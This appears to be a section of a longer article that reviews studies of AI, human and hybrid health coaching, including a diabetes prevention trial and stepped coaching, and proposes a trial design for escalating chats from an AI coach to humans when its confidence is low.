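Health coaching should be one of the easier places to combine an AI with human backup, because a coach can often wait until the next day to contact a client and many clients are glad of the call. But researchers have seldom studied the two together. Loughnane, Laiti and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching in digital health*, searched the literature up to February 2025 and included 35 studies of digital programmes with interactive coaching. A human did the coaching in 18, an AI in 13, and both in only four.

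The full number of hybrid studies is higher, because Loughnane and colleagues left out programmes whose main outcome was a clinical measure, such as weight or blood sugar, and coaching that was part of medical treatment. These rules exclude most weight-loss trials and the back pain trial in which an AI allocated therapists' time.

### Four studies with an AI and a coach

The four hybrid studies are Alley et al. (2016), Moreno-Blanco et al. (2019), Damschroder et al. (2020), and Santini et al. (2023). The details here come from the review.

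| Study | What the software did | What the coach did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley and colleagues, 84 Australian adults, 8 weeks | Gave tailored exercise advice on a website | Held four video sessions of 10 to 15 minutes | Weekly activity rose by 150 minutes with coaching, 123 with the website alone and 34 on a waiting list |
| Moreno-Blanco and colleagues, 20 Spanish adults, 3 weeks | Recommended activities and sent short tips | Monitored, changed and approved the recommendations | Users read 88% of the tips, but the study didn't measure change in activity |
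| Damschroder and colleagues, 358 US veterans, 12 months | Tracked activity through a wearable device and sent messages | Made three 30-minute phone calls over nine weeks | Weekly active minutes fell by 41 with coaching and 65 without, a difference that chance could explain |
| Santini and colleagues, 91 Italian and Dutch adults, 10 weeks | Set goals with users through an on-screen character | Supported users in the first phase, then withdrew | Activity rose while the coach was involved, then levelled off |

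In the Australian study, most of the gain seems to have come from the website, which added 89 minutes a week compared with the waiting list. The video sessions added another 27. People who completed the coaching also spent over twice as long on the website as the others, but they may have been more motivated from the start.

Loughnane and colleagues conclude from the study by Santini and colleagues that the benefits faded once human support ended. The activity figures are weak evidence for this. The share of people with low activity fell from 8.2% to 6% with the coach and rose to 8.3% without, but in a group this small each change amounts to one or two people. The participants' comments that they wanted continued human support for motivation, confidence and help with the technology are more persuasive.

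The Spanish study is the only one in which the coach checked the AI's work, by approving its recommendations before clients received them. Loughnane and colleagues don't report how often the coach changed a recommendation, which would be the most useful figure because it would show how many poor recommendations would otherwise have reached clients. In the other three studies, clients got coaching according to a schedule or phase. As the review describes them, none of the four studies let the AI decide when a client needed the coach.

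These systems are also much simpler than current ones. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system built on Gemini 2.0 models, in which one software agent analyses data from wearable devices, another supplies medical knowledge and a third coaches the user. Users and professional coaches rated the system's conversations, but these ratings do not measure whether anyone became healthier.

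To design the system, Heydari and colleagues sorted 1,370 questions that people had put to Google's search, chatbot and fitness services into four categories: general knowledge, personal data, wellness advice and personal symptoms. One example of the last category is someone with an itchy throat and trouble swallowing, which could be a cold or the start of a serious allergic reaction. Clients evidently don't keep to coaching topics, so an AI coach needs a route to a clinician as well as to a human coach.

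### A diabetes trial with no coaches behind the AI

The best evidence on AI coaching comes from a trial in which the AI programme had no human backup. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 US adults who had overweight or obesity and prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). They referred half to an automated programme and half to a programme that human coaches ran remotely.

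The automated programme consisted of the Sweetch app and a wireless scale. According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the app uses data such as steps, location, calendar entries and weight to work out what is holding the person back, for example a lack of opportunity when the calendar is full. It then sends a suitable message, checks whether the person acts on it, and adjusts later messages accordingly. The company's staff could help with installation, but nobody coached the participants. In the other group, trained coaches offered 16 weekly sessions and then met participants every two to four weeks.

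To meet the trial's goal, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below the diabetes level of 6.5%. They also had to achieve at least one of these after 12 months:

- a weight loss of at least 5%
- a weight loss of at least 4% and at least 150 minutes of activity a week
- a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.2 percentage points

In the AI group, 58 of 183 people (31.7%) met the goal, compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the group with human coaches. Mathioudakis and colleagues describe the AI programme as *non-inferior*, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance, which was 15 percentage points. The one-sided 95% interval extended to a difference of 8.2 points in favour of the coaches, which is within that margin.

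The non-inferior result is compatible with the AI programme helping eight fewer people in every hundred. The margin was also generous, because the AI programme would have passed a trial of this size with a success rate of about 25%. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many participants would have met the goal anyway, and HbA1c can vary by 0.2 points between tests for no important reason.

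The two programmes may also have reached the same result in different ways. In the AI group, 93.4% of people started their programme, compared with 82.7% in the other group. Assuming that nobody succeeded without starting, the success rate among those who started was 34% with the AI and 39% with human coaches. This comparison is not fair, because people who start a coached programme may be more determined than those who start an AI one. But it suggests that the app succeeded partly because people could begin at once, without fitting sessions into their week.

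This is still a single trial. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reviewed 11 studies, and this was the only randomised one. Ten of the 11 evaluated commercial products. (Ekwunife and colleagues give the trial's combined result as 12.6% against 12.4%, but those figures probably cover only one of the ways to meet the goal.)

The trial provides no evidence for or against escalation, because no one in the AI group could be passed to a coach. Giving a coach to the 125 people in that group who didn't meet the goal would have left the group's success rate near 32% if the app and the coaches help the same kind of person, but could have raised it to 64% if they help entirely different people. The data fit either possibility, because each participant got only one of the two programmes.

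The trial also did not test escalation to a clinician. Abusamaan and colleagues excluded people who were pregnant or had a recent heart attack or stroke, a pacemaker, dementia or a major psychiatric disorder, among other exclusions, and participants kept their usual doctors.

EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* covers a later study of patients' preferences, which results on weight and blood sugar don't measure. It reports that patients still value human relationships in this kind of support, and adds that future AI systems might narrow the gap by making users feel more accountable to others.

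### Moving people up to a coach

*Stepped coaching* combines app-based and human coaching. Everyone starts with the app. After a few weeks the service checks each person's progress and moves those who aren't responding to a human coach. They can return to the app if their progress improves.

Conventional coaching programmes also vary the amount of contact, but usually on a fixed schedule. Loughnane and colleagues found that long programmes typically started with weekly sessions and moved to fortnightly and then monthly ones. This reduces contact for everyone, including people who are struggling.

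The trial described earlier tested whether adding phone coaching helped people who were losing too little weight in an online program. Judging from its figures, brief coaching led to about 1.3 kg of additional weight loss, which could be due to chance, and extended coaching led to about 1.8 kg. The extra half kilogram from extended coaching cost about $102 per person, or roughly $200 per kilogram, which is four times the cost per kilogram of brief coaching.

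Such a trial needs a comparison group that gets no coaching, because people who have a bad first month often do better in the second without any help. Some of them were ill, on holiday or weighed at an unlucky time. A service that moved them all up to a coach would credit the coach with improvement that would have happened anyway.

In other designs, such as those of the back pain trial and Project ReLearn, an algorithm chooses the amount of contact every week. This can allow an earlier response than a single check, but coaches' workload then varies from week to week, and clients may not know whom they will hear from next.

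The trigger for a step up must also allow for noisy measurements. Someone who weighs 90 kg and is meant to lose half a kilogram a week can easily weigh a kilogram more on Tuesday than on Monday. A rule that compares two single readings would send many people to a coach because of temporary changes in weight, such as those after a salty dinner. Comparing weekly averages makes this less likely but delays the step up.

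People who stop using the app don't provide any readings. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, analysed 151 people from the AI group of the diabetes trial. Over 330 days, half opened the app on 98 days or fewer, and a quarter on 34 or fewer. The odds of meeting the goal were 2.6 times as high among the third who used the app most as among the third who used it least (95% interval 1.1 to 6.0).

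This doesn't prove that more use led to better results, since people who are losing weight have a reason to keep opening the app. But inactivity is an easy trigger to detect, and inactive users are less likely to succeed. Actual use may also be lower than reported, because Lalani and colleagues could include only people with results at 12 months.

An automated programme may already have a person who follows up when participants stop responding. *Gamified Optimized Diabetes Management With Artificial Intelligence–Powered Rural Telehealth Intervention (GODART)* (Mehta, John and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial with 88 adults with type 2 diabetes. All of them get daily automated phone calls about diet, exercise, medication and blood sugar, and they are randomly assigned to weekly coaching from either a human or a machine. Participants do not switch between the two because of poor progress,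 but if they stop answering, a research coordinator makes up to three attempts to find out why. This follow-up helps keep people in the trial, but in an ordinary service it would be a handoff to a human that someone would have to pay for.

### Lack of progress and low confidence

Stepped coaching responds to several weeks of a client's results, while a confidence signal concerns a single answer, so they can lead to opposite decisions about escalation.

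Suppose the man in the running example has walked every day for two months and lost 4 kg. A stepped programme would class him as a success and leave him with the app, even on the evening he asks about his dizziness. Another client has not exercised for three weeks. Each time she opens the app, it suggests a ten-minute walk after lunch, and its high confidence in that advice is justified. She needs a coach because good advice isn't working, but a rule that escalates only when the app's confidence is low would not refer her to one.

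The two kinds of alert also call for different people and different response times. A client who has stalled needs someone good at motivation, and the call can wait a couple of days. A doubtful answer about a new medication needs a clinician the same evening. If both kinds of alert go into a single queue, the many stalled clients could delay the few urgent questions.

One advantage of using lack of progress as a trigger is that the service also gets feedback on the people it doesn't escalate. A wireless scale records the weight of everyone who uses it, with or without a coach, so a stepped programme can see which of the people it didn't escalate later failed. It can then adjust its escalation rule, provided it also tracks people who stop weighing themselves.

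### When a human coach joins the chat

An AI replies to clients within seconds, and a human can't match that. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how clients might react to slower replies. *Motivational interviewing* is a style of conversation in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of giving instructions. Eighteen adults in Singapore each had three text chats of about 20 minutes, one with a scripted chatbot, one with a human who had recently trained in the method, and one with Aimi, an AI coach that runs on Llama 3.3-70B.

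An expert then rated the transcripts. Of the remarks participants made for or against changing, a median of 91% favoured change with Aimi, compared with 73% with the human and 67% with the scripted chatbot. Participants' own ratings of the three didn't differ significantly. They described the human as empathetic and supportive but slow to respond, and Aimi as fluid and personal but sometimes long-winded.

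The human's slower replies were one reason Shenoi and colleagues couldn't fully randomise the order of the chats, and differences in speed also made it hard to hide who was replying.

The delay matters in a mid-chat handoff because the client would notice it just as the conversation became difficult. Suppose a client takes 30 seconds to write each message. If the AI replies in 5 seconds, a 20-minute chat has room for about 34 exchanges. If a coach needs a minute to think and type, there is room for 13. The coach in the study had been there from the first message. A coach who took over halfway would be even slower at first, because she would have to read the conversation.

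Nobody in the study experienced a handoff, so it can't show whether clients would give up during one. A client who knows that a person is reading the chat may be happy to wait. The study also had only one human coach, a novice. The participants role-played inactive people, although two thirds met the usual exercise guidelines, and someone with a real worry might be more or less patient than they were.

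A service can avoid some of the problem by having the coach phone the client instead of typing. The AI could tell the client that a coach will call within the hour, and stay available for simple questions until then. This suits questions about motivation or diet. If the client has symptoms, the AI should first explain what to do if the symptoms get worse.

One step in Aimi's design detects messages that stray from the topic, such as a complaint about work in a session about exercise, and steers the client back. A service that used such a step would have to check for symptoms first, or the AI might treat the man's dizziness as a distraction and return to his walking goals instead of handing him off.

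### A trial of confidence-triggered coaching

None of the coaching studies described so far used a model's low confidence to bring in a coach. A trial of this would need to separate the value of the signal from the value of human contact in general, since clients might do better with any extra attention. Three groups of clients could use the same AI coach, with the model version fixed for the whole trial:

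1. A coach steps in when the AI's confidence in an answer falls below a threshold.
2. A coach steps in equally often, but at randomly chosen moments.
3. No coach steps in because of confidence or by chance.

All three groups would keep the rules that send danger signs to a nurse, the option to ask for a human, and a step up to a coach for clients who make no progress. In the first two groups, the coach would get the same request to check the AI's last answer and contact the client. If the first group did better than the second, that would mean the signal identifies useful moments for a coach to step in. If the second did better than the third, that would mean extra contact helps regardless of timing.

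The team would first need a silent run to calibrate the signal on the service's own chats and estimate how many handoffs to expect. If 400 clients chat three times a week, flagging 5% of chats would produce 60 handoffs a week, which would take 15 hours of coaching at 15 minutes each. If the coaches have only ten hours a week, the team has to flag fewer chats or hire someone before the trial begins. Each group in the trial should also have its own coaches.

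For the main outcome, a panel of coaches and clinicians could read transcripts without knowing the client's group and decide which chats had needed a human. The team would then count how many of those clients heard from a suitable person within a set time. Suppose 60% do under the existing rules and chance contacts, and 75% do when the confidence signal is added. The trial would need about 150 chats that needed a human in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

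If 1% of chats need a human, the trial would need about 15,000 chats per group. At three chats a week for 12 weeks, that is roughly 420 clients per group, and somewhat more because chats with the same client tend to be alike. The panel couldn't read every chat and would have to use a sample, which would make the result less precise and so require a larger trial.

The team should also record weight or activity, coaches' hours, time to contact, and how many clients stop using the app in the week after a handoff, since a slow human reply might irritate them. To find out how a coach should step in, the team could use the design of the pilot by Mehta and colleagues, which tests two kinds of coaching and two kinds of financial reward in the same participants. Within the first two groups, the team would randomize whether the coach joins the chat or phones the client later that day.
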